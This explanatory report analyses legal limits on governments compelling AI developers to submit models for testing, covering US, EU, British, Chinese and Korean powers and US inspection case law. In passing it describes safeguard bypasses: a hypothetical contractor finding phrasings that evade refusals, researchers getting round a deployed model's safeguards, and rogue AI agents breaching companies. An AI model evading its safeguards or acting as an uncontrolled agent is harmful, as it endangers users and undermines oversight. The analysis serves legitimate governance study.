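# Purpose limits on state powers to compel testing of AI models

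## What governments ask for when they test AI models, and what can go wrong

Compelled testing is testing of an AI model by or for a government when the law requires the developer to give access. A purpose limit ties that testing to a stated aim by restricting what officials may demand from the developer and what they may later do with the model and anything they learn from it. Most government testing in 2026 is still voluntary for developers, but the European Union has been able to demand access since August, and legislators in London and Washington are considering powers of their own. Such laws are new, so much of the thinking about their limits has to come from older fields such as data protection, business inspections and arms control.

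### Models, weights and evaluations

A model, in this context, is a large computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that nobody wrote by hand. During training, a computer adjusts billions of these numbers, the weights, until the program predicts text or completes tasks well. The weights are where the value lies: whoever copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's knowledge, and can alter it. Ordinary customers never touch them. They have API access, which means that they send inputs and receive outputs while the model stays on the developer's computers. (Some developers publish their weights. For those models the argument is about access before release.)

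An evaluation is a structured attempt to measure what a model can do. Testers pick an ability that worries them, such as breaking into computer networks, and build tasks that require it. One task might be a simulated company network with a target file on the last server. Testers give the model the tools a human attacker would have, run it many times, and count how often it reaches the file. Then they compare its success rate with that of earlier models or human experts.

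A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, which hides whether they could have carried them out, so testers often want a version with refusals and filters reduced. According to the technology news site The Next Web, developers frequently supply such versions to US testers, who look for routes to biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour that would be difficult to control at scale. Limits on testing powers are hard to draft because a tester who finds nothing can nearly always give an honest technical reason for wanting more access.

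### Who tests for governments

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* outlines the terms, which cover evaluation before public release, assessment afterwards, joint research, and testing in classified environments if needed. Evaluators from across government may take part. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

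The announcement also says that the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, and that they are to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". That last aim belongs to economic and foreign policy. Officials stated it openly, and a developer is free to accept it, but the government evidently had purposes beyond safety from the start.

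CAISI is also fragile. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that it had $10 million a year in funding, about an eighth as much as its British counterpart, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. CAISI recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the May 2026 agreements use the old name.

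Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models cross a classified threshold of hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing that ability in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot check what aims the framework sets or whether it restricts what agencies do with the results.

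Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and for the risk of misuse, usually before release. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute has technical credibility but no legal power to make a company share a model. The European Union's AI Office is nearly the opposite, because it is primarily a regulator. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it.

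### Voluntary and compelled access

Companies that give CAISI voluntary access to their models can withdraw from the agreements at any time, The Next Web wrote when the centre signed the latest of them. No statute requires evaluation before release, and CAISI cannot block or delay a launch.

The British version of this arrangement ran into difficulty in autumn 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both firms to keep the models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. The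 White House had dropped the request by 11 October, if the Telegraph report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) is right. On 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government.

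Much of this story depends on unnamed sources, and neither company had commented when the reports ran. Even so, British testers seem to have lost early access to two leading developers' models and regained it within three weeks, without any change in British law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in the country's framework. A statute might have helped less than the committee hopes. The committee itself notes that US and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. If two governments give a company conflicting instructions, it will probably obey the one at home.

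When a government compels access to a model, the developer has to provide it and normally faces a penalty for refusing. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that learns its model has gone to some other part of the government can stop cooperating, and officials know this. Compulsion removes that protection, so the limits the developer could have enforced by withdrawing have to be written into the law.

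The line between voluntary and compulsory testing is less sharp in practice than on paper. The Next Web interpreted the voluntary agreements as partly a way for companies to show cooperation before it became compulsory, when several draft bills would have made evaluation mandatory. A firm that expects to be punished for refusing has not consented in any strong sense, and it also lacks the safeguards that a statute would bring.

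### The case for compulsion

In the United States, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its new model may decline to submit the model for testing and release it anyway. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have better options than refusing, because it could limit the testing while still appearing cooperative to outsiders. It could offer testers three days instead of three weeks, provide only the version with its safeguards on, or leave out the model that it runs solely inside the company.

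A bad decision about releasing a model mostly harms people outside the company that made it. If a model helps a criminal group shut down a hospital's computers, the patients had no say in its release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that safety currently depends on the discretion of a few executives, and compares this with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly argues, on constitutional grounds, that a government answerable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. A government cannot properly make those decisions if it sees only what a developer chooses to show it.

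Independent testers outside government do not fill the gap. Hatheway notes that the nonprofit METR gets early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing credits from AI companies, while groups without such relationships often cannot get full access to models and training data. METR may do excellent work on these terms, but it still depends on the companies agreeing to give it access.

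Opponents answer that compelling developers to submit to tests reduces access to their technology. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, attacks a clause on AI developers that the British government proposed in October. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The worry is reasonable for a country that depends on foreign models, but the UK had no power to compel testing at the time, so the 7% figure cannot measure how such a power would affect releases.

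A more serious doubt seems to be that compulsion gives officials access to models but doesn't make them competent to test them. Developers will always know more about their models than evaluators do, and a company under orders may hand over only what the order lists. Hatheway wants mandatory independent testing, but would trust a review led by intelligence agencies and shaped by industry no more than the executives' discretion. The argument for compulsion therefore strongly supports a power to have specific questions answered by people able to answer them, but not a general right to hold models.

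### Three harms that limits should prevent

**Use for other aims.** A government may obtain a model for one test and gradually shift to using it for something else, which is usually called mission creep. Suppose a ministry demands a version of a model without safeguards to learn whether it can find unknown software flaws, and within a week it finds thirty in a popular brand of router. That completes the test, but an intelligence unit in the same building asks to keep the copy running and the flaws secret, since both would help it break into foreign networks. If the ministry agrees, nothing has been stolen, but households go on using routers that their own government knows are unsafe, and the developer has in effect become an arms supplier without its consent.

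Governments want to use these models as well as test them. In May The Next Web reported that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that the EU was demanding access to it for European cyber defence. The Cabinet Office has described pilots in which AI helped to identify and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. No one has reported that any of this involved diverting a copy supplied for testing, and cyber defence is a respectable use. But a model already in a government laboratory would be the easiest one for a government to use.

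**Leakage through testers.** Capability leakage occurs when testers leak a model's weights, access credentials, or knowledge of how to draw dangerous abilities from it. Theft of the weights would be the worst form, but a leak can involve much less. For example, a contractor might spend a month finding phrasings that get past a model's refusals, keep her notes on a private laptop, and leave the laptop on a train. Whoever found it would have working instructions for misusing a product that millions of people can reach, even though the weights were still safe with the developer.

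Every additional tester adds to this risk, including the evaluators from across government whom the CAISI agreements allow in, with good reason, for their expertise. Testing bodies and developers also recruit from the same small pool of people, so someone who has examined one company's unreleased model may be working for its competitor a year later.

**Pressure on developers unrelated to safety.** An examination just before a launch takes a company's time and money whatever it finds, so a government can use the power to order one as leverage. For example, a minister might dislike a chatbot's answers about immigration. The ministry could order a full examination for hacking risk a week before the next version is due, then a second and a third. Each order on its own would cite a lawful aim, but an official could mention that the examinations might stop if the answers changed.

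The closest real case is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which The Next Web describes as a blacklisting. The designation came after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It was a procurement measure, so it is weak evidence of how officials would handle a testing power, but it does show a government department punishing a developer over a dispute about use. Political influence may also lead to leniency. After CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the industry. ABC News reported that others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

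Better security would have protected the contractor's notes, but it would not have stopped the intelligence unit, whose staff presumably hold every clearance they need, or the minister. Purpose limits are needed for those two cases.

### Purpose limitation as two rules

Purpose limitation is the principle that officials who obtain access or information for one stated aim may not use it for another unless someone with the authority to do so approves the change. In a testing law, the principle must also limit what officials can demand to what the stated aim requires.

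A law can limit what an agency may demand but not how it uses what it gets, or the reverse. With only the first limit, an agency could request API access to measure a model's hacking ability, then pass the results to trade negotiators. If the law limits only use, an agency could take a full copy of the weights to answer a question that API access would have settled. Even if the agency used the copy for nothing else, it would have created another target for theft. Both limits also depend on how precisely the law states the purpose of the test. If the stated purpose is "national security", almost any demand or later use would fit it.

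The idea of purpose limits comes from data protection. A 1981 Council of Europe convention contained it, and its best-known form today is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with them. A related principle, data minimisation, limits the data to what is necessary for those purposes. Together, the two principles roughly correspond to the rules on demand and later use.

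Incompatible is the word that does the work, and Article 6(4) lists what to weigh in applying it:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, in particular the relationship between the people concerned and the organisation
- the nature of the data, above all whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- the safeguards in place, such as encryption

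The GDPR protects people, so a company could not invoke this test to protect its model weights. The test would still be a good model for a testing law, because it sorts cases well. For example, if testers send the records of a hacking evaluation to the national cyber-defence centre so that it can fix the flaws they reveal, the new purpose is close to the original one and the developer would have expected such a use. If the testers instead send the records to a department that is negotiating a price with the developer, the new purpose is unrelated to the original one, the developer had no choice about supplying the records, and their reuse harms it.

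Two features of the GDPR would need care if copied into rules on AI testing. First, the compatibility test applies only where neither consent nor a suitable law covers the new use, so a legislature can authorise uses that would fail the test. Second, the regulation treats further use for scientific research, with safeguards, as compatible with the original purpose. That exception is sensible for hospital records, but in AI testing it could leave the purpose limit with little effect, because nearly everything an evaluator does with a model is research of some sort.

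The deeper difficulty is that data protection law was developed for files, whereas a model is a tool. A taxpayer's file can do harm only after someone reads it and acts on it. An agency that holds the weights of a model good at hacking can use it to hack, run it on as many machines as it can afford, and retrain its copy to hack better. Testing is also hard to tell apart from use. Running the model against a simulated network may involve the same staff, the same computers and almost the same instructions as running it against a real one. An auditor can ask why an official opened a particular tax file, but to tell whether a model was being tested or used, the auditor would have to know which network it was connected to.

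That makes a rule on later use hard to enforce once a government has a copy. With API access, the developer still runs the model, can keep its own record of what testers do, and can cut the connection when the test ends. So the rule on what governments can demand matters more for models than for files.

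## Where the legal power to compel testing comes from

Before anyone can limit what a government demands from a developer, they need to know whether it can demand anything. A lawyer whose client has just received a request for a model can find out by asking four questions, and so can an official drafting a new power who wants to know what already exists:

1. Which statute gives the power, does it give it to this agency, and is it still in force? An executive order or policy paper can tell officials what to do, but it normally can't create a duty for a company.
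2. Does the statute cover the thing demanded? Many laws let officials collect information or inspect records, and a report about a model is much less than access to the model.
3. For what purpose did the legislature grant the power, and does testing fall within it?
4. What happens to a company that refuses, and who decides?

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act expressly provides for access to the model itself. No US federal statute does, so American officials have to look for authority in laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

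### The Defense Production Act

The law usually proposed as the source of this power is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three working parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and prioritize them over other orders. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers.

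One of those other powers, in section 705, lets the president require reports from a company, inspect its books, records, premises and property, and issue subpoenas. Wilful refusal is a crime. Under the section's own purpose limit, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and officials must make sure that no other agency already has adequate data.

President Biden used Title VII in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2 of that order required companies training the most powerful models to report on their training, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The order entitled the government to the test results but gave it no right to run the models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),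 which also administers export controls, proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the Defense Production Act (DPA) probably could not support a demand for the model itself. They wrote in May, when the White House was considering a review system that would give the government first access to new models. Title I of the act concerns contracts for national defence, and Title III concerns incentives to produce. Title VII allows inspections, but mainly to help officials administer the rest of the act and find weak points in supply chains that matter in a war. They think compelled disclosure of a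 model fits none of these titles neatly, because vetting a commercial model before release has little connection to any specific defence effort or to industrial capacity. They also briefly dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would be unlikely to accept the stretched interpretation that either would require.

The argument against using section 705 to compel testing is stronger on the law's purpose than on its wording. The section covers property, a file of weights is arguably property, and running a model might count as inspecting it. But the government would struggle to show that a test for hacking ability helps it administer a law about industrial production.

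The best counter-reading relies instead on Title I, which lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Time on a running model is plausibly a service, so the president could try to allocate a month of it to government testers. The 2023 order also makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA doesn't reach AI at all. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the law's possible application to AI as substantial.

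A lot would then depend on whether the government was asking for an existing product or a new one. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations by default let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. API access is clearly an existing product. A version of the model with its safeguards off looks more like a new one, but a developer that has already given such a version to CAISI would have trouble claiming it doesn't supply one.

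This reading also has weaknesses. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US appeals court for the armed forces, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Baker also thinks Congress would have needed to state clearly that companies must supply things they don't ordinarily make. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from vague wording. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president must first find that the material is scarce and critical. "Scarce" is an odd description of software, because a company can copy it at almost no cost, although the computers that run it may well be scarce.

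A court would probably uphold a demand for reports and might uphold one for API access. It would be more likely to reject an order for the weights or for a specially built version. Even if courts accepted it, Title I would be a bad basis for testing, because an agency that obtained a model this way would be a customer buying a service for national defence and would have no duty to limit itself to tests.

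No court has had to decide any of this. On 24 February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA if Anthropic did not accept its terms for military use by that Friday, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday, and it designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. Baker thinks the mere availability of a doubtful power can give officials enough leverage to get what they want.

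The power may also lapse soon. Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the stopgap funding bill that became law in early September, moved the date to 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the permanent provisions, though by the section's own terms the information power continues for two years after the act ends.

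### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It is the closest thing the United States has to a national scheme for testing models before release.

Section 3(a) requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, uses it to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model. Agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, it is a purpose limit of a kind, but it limits which models qualify, not what testers may examine once they have access to one.

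Section 3(b) requires the same agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building would qualify, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that will get the model early. The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the release to those partners, and the public release may come later. The order does not define access, which could mean anything from API access to a copy of the weights, and it sets no rule on deleting copies afterwards.

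Section 3(b) also makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A nondisclosure term stops an agency from passing a model or its findings to outsiders, while a use restriction would limit the purposes for which the agency itself could use them. The order requires some use restriction but leaves its content to the unpublished framework. Section 2, meanwhile, tells agencies to make it easier for government bodies, hospitals, banks and utilities to use covered frontier models for cyber defence. The requirement on "use", a term the order does not define, is the only part of the order that could keep testing separate from use.

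**Mandatory licensing, section 3(c).** Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or permits before a developer releases a model. This only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for such a requirement. An agency with a licensing power under another law keeps it, because section 5(a) preserves the authority that other laws give to government departments.

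Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials. Presidents put this clause in most executive orders. Here it means that if a tester used a model in a way the framework forbids, the developer could not sue on the basis of the order and would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

The order therefore does not require developers to do anything and contains no penalty for declining to participate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a possible weakness.

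### The June 2026 export-control directive

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it had another way to influence releases when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. An "is informed" letter privately imposes that requirement on a single company, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but the one to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

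Anthropic had recently launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards for public use. Before the launch, the US government and the British AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way round them, and Amazon told US officials.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter.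 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Three days later Lutnick wrote again. He now allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. On the same day OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

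Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give the government access to frontier models for evaluation before release and computing power for joint research.

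#### Was the directive lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Commerce cited. The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a rule covering every foreign person.

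The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because users with API access never receive the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce would likely reply that a foreign laboratory could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this is a stretch, because BIS has decided that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

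Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, took a more favorable view of the government's position and called the legal framework plausible on its face. A model's weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but a control on weights alone would affect foreign employees but not ordinary customers.

#### The two readings

The government described this as a security emergency. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Later events give this account some support. Anthropic trained a new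 filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, CAISI tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong, and Commerce lifted the controls.

Critics saw the directive as an overreaction or a punishment. Anthropic called the bypass narrow, and its tests showed that weaker public models could find the same flaws. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the directive against Anthropic, which his department had already blacklisted.

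The public evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more, and officials may well have had both. Either way, export law gives Commerce no right to test a model, but after it used its power to stop foreign access, the dispute ended with Anthropic promising to cooperate on future releases. Most of the promised cooperation had nothing to do with the flaw that Amazon found. Anthropic might have promised much of this anyway, since it already let the government test its models and had said publicly that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. But Commerce can now treat a breach of those promises as a reason to restore the controls. Spencer Fane notes that the June letter contains no criteria for doing so and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

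#### Whether testing is still voluntary

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the federal framework voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane reach similar conclusions. OpenAI's limited release supports this view, although the company described it as a short-term step towards wider availability and nobody has reported an explicit threat.

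However, Anthropic had cooperated, and the directive came anyway. If taking part in tests doesn't protect a company, the threat of export controls is a weaker reason to join than it first appears. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, concluded instead that laboratories will now constantly have to watch for inventive uses of old laws. A company in that position will probably agree to most requests, even those outside the framework.

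The pressure also varies by company. It is greatest for an American company that runs its own models and sells access worldwide, because a single letter can cut off its foreign customers overnight. MacCarthy notes that the framework apparently leaves out models whose weights the developer publishes. Executive Order 14409 is legally voluntary, but that word poorly describes the choice Anthropic or OpenAI faces when an official asks for early access.

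### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain's AI Security Institute still has no power to demand a model for testing. It tested Fable 5 because Anthropic agreed. The clause on AI developers that the government proposed in October is not yet law. Some British regulators have testing powers for narrower purposes. For example, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator Ofcom require certain online services to let it watch tests of their systems remotely. That power exists to enforce duties about harmful content, so Ofcom could hardly use it to find out whether a model can break into a power station's network.

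**China's** Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, the first of which concern political content. Officials can also inspect a service, and the provider must then explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, even if those models are dangerous.

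The Chinese measures require inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, which limits only disclosure. China's Cybersecurity Law does restrict use, by allowing authorities to use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. It is unclear whether this restriction covers inspections of AI services, and cybersecurity is a broad enough purpose to permit many uses.

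**South Korea's** AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand material from a company or send officials into its offices to examine books, documents and other items. It can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. Disobeying the order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act does not expressly mention running a model, so officials who wanted to test one would have to argue that the model is an item they can examine.

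## What courts require of inspections of private business

Officials with statutory power to demand an AI model still face legal limits on how they use that power, and a developer can challenge their orders in court. In the United States, the developer would argue mainly from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In Europe, it would rely on EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The leading cases concern places such as a warehouse, a scrapyard and a motel, so lawyers have to apply them to AI models by analogy.

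### Warrants for routine inspections

In November 1963, a San Francisco housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that a tenant was living on the ground floor, which the inspector believed the building's permit did not allow. The tenant turned inspectors away three times because they had no warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could not punish him for refusing. The Court reasoned that without a warrant, an occupant could not tell whether the law required an inspection of his home, how far the inspector could search, or whether the inspector had any authority. He could find out only by refusing and risking a conviction. A judge could settle those points in advance without questioning the city's decision to inspect the area.

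The justices also made this kind of warrant easy to get. In a criminal case, police need evidence that a particular place contains a particular thing, but for a housing inspection, officials only have to show reasonable standards for choosing which areas to inspect, such as the age and condition of the buildings.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to businesses in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). Seattle had convicted a man for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a citywide check. The justices reversed the conviction but added that officials may reasonably inspect businesses in many more situations than homes.

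In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. He told the owner that no one had complained and that the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused him entry, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the owner. The Court said the agency could get a warrant by showing a judge that it had chosen the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how workers were spread across industries. The warrant would also tell the owner the scope and objects of the search, and the inspector would be expected to stay within them. In effect, the warrant is a purpose limit approved by someone outside the agency.

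A testing agency could fairly easily write a neutral plan, such as testing every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, in order of planned release. This would make it harder for a minister to order repeated examinations of a company because its chatbot had annoyed him. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an official who wanted to target one could probably find a neutral-sounding criterion that fitted only that company. A judge would need to ask why the agency chose that criterion as well as whether the company met it.

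### The right to object before paying a penalty

Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a challenge brought by motel owners, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by a 5–4 vote. The majority held that the subject of an administrative inspection must normally have an opportunity for pre-compliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker reviews the demand before the subject faces a penalty for refusing it. Without that opportunity, the majority wrote, police could search a hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation, and the owner would still risk punishment by refusing the next search.

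This requirement is modest, because the review takes place only if the owner objects, and an administrative law judge can carry it out. An officer can begin with an administrative subpoena, a simple form demanding the records, which the agency issues itself without evidence of wrongdoing. The owner can then ask the judge to cancel it. Federal agencies had about 335 powers to issue such subpoenas in 2002, according to a Justice Department report that the majority cited. Officers who suspect that an owner will alter the records can guard them until the hearing. They can also get a warrant without telling the owner, which keeps the inspection a surprise.

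Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought it reasonable for police to look through a guest register, and argued that the majority's procedures would be unworkable in a city with some 2,000 motels. An earlier dissent, in *See*, had raised a similar concern, citing figures from Portland, Oregon, where householders refused about one in six voluntary home inspections. These arguments have much less force for AI, because there are so few frontier developers in the country that hearing an objection from every one would add little to a court's work.

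A developer might be able to sue before receiving an abusive order. The majority in *Patel* confirmed that a business can challenge an inspection law itself, and the motel owners won because the city's rule contained no review procedure. A testing power enacted without such a procedure could therefore be struck down before any official has used it.

The rule applies only to searches without consent, so it doesn't protect a company that lets CAISI test its models under a voluntary agreement, even if the company agreed partly because it feared export controls. The rule probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic against the export-control directive of June 2026, because that directive didn't order the company to hand anything over.

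### Closely regulated industries

American courts allow inspections without a warrant or pre-compliance review in a few industries that governments have long supervised closely. The argument is that someone who opens a gun shop knows inspectors will come and accepts this as part of the business.

The most permissive case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers walked into a Brooklyn scrapyard in 1982 and asked the owner for his licence and the book in which state law required him to record vehicles and parts. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from cars in the yard, checked them against a police computer, found that some were stolen and arrested him. The justices upheld the search. They held that an inspection without a warrant in a closely regulated industry is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

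1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further that scheme.
3. The statute provides an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that inspections will happen and what they will cover, and must limit inspectors' discretion in time, place and scope.

New York met all three requirements. Car theft was a serious problem, stolen parts moved through scrapyards so quickly that inspectors needed to arrive unannounced, and the statute allowed them to inspect only during business hours and to examine only records, vehicles and parts.

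By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. The majority in *Patel* refused to add hotels, because they are not intrinsically dangerous and most of the rules they follow apply to other businesses too. Little's *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* reads the decision as apparently narrowing the whole warrant exception for such industries. New York's highest court had rejected that exception under the state's own constitution in 1992.

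The government's best argument for treating frontier AI as the fifth such industry is the danger of the technology. The justices in *Burger* repeated an earlier warning that it would be absurd to exempt a hazardous new industry, such as nuclear power, from warrantless inspection merely because its regulation was recent. A model that can break into a hospital's network arguably poses a clearer risk to the public than a scrapyard like the one in *Burger*.

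Danger alone hasn't been enough to bring an industry under the exception for closely regulated industries. The exception depends on regulation so thorough that an owner must know inspectors will come, and no federal statute in the United States licenses AI developers or requires them to submit models for testing. A new testing law could not easily meet this standard by itself. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, called it bootstrapping to treat the inspections as proof that an industry is closely regulated, and the *Patel* majority remarked that Los Angeles had wisely not tried this argument. A court would probably refuse to apply the exception to AI developers today, but it might decide differently if Congress passed a full licensing system and companies had worked under it for some years.

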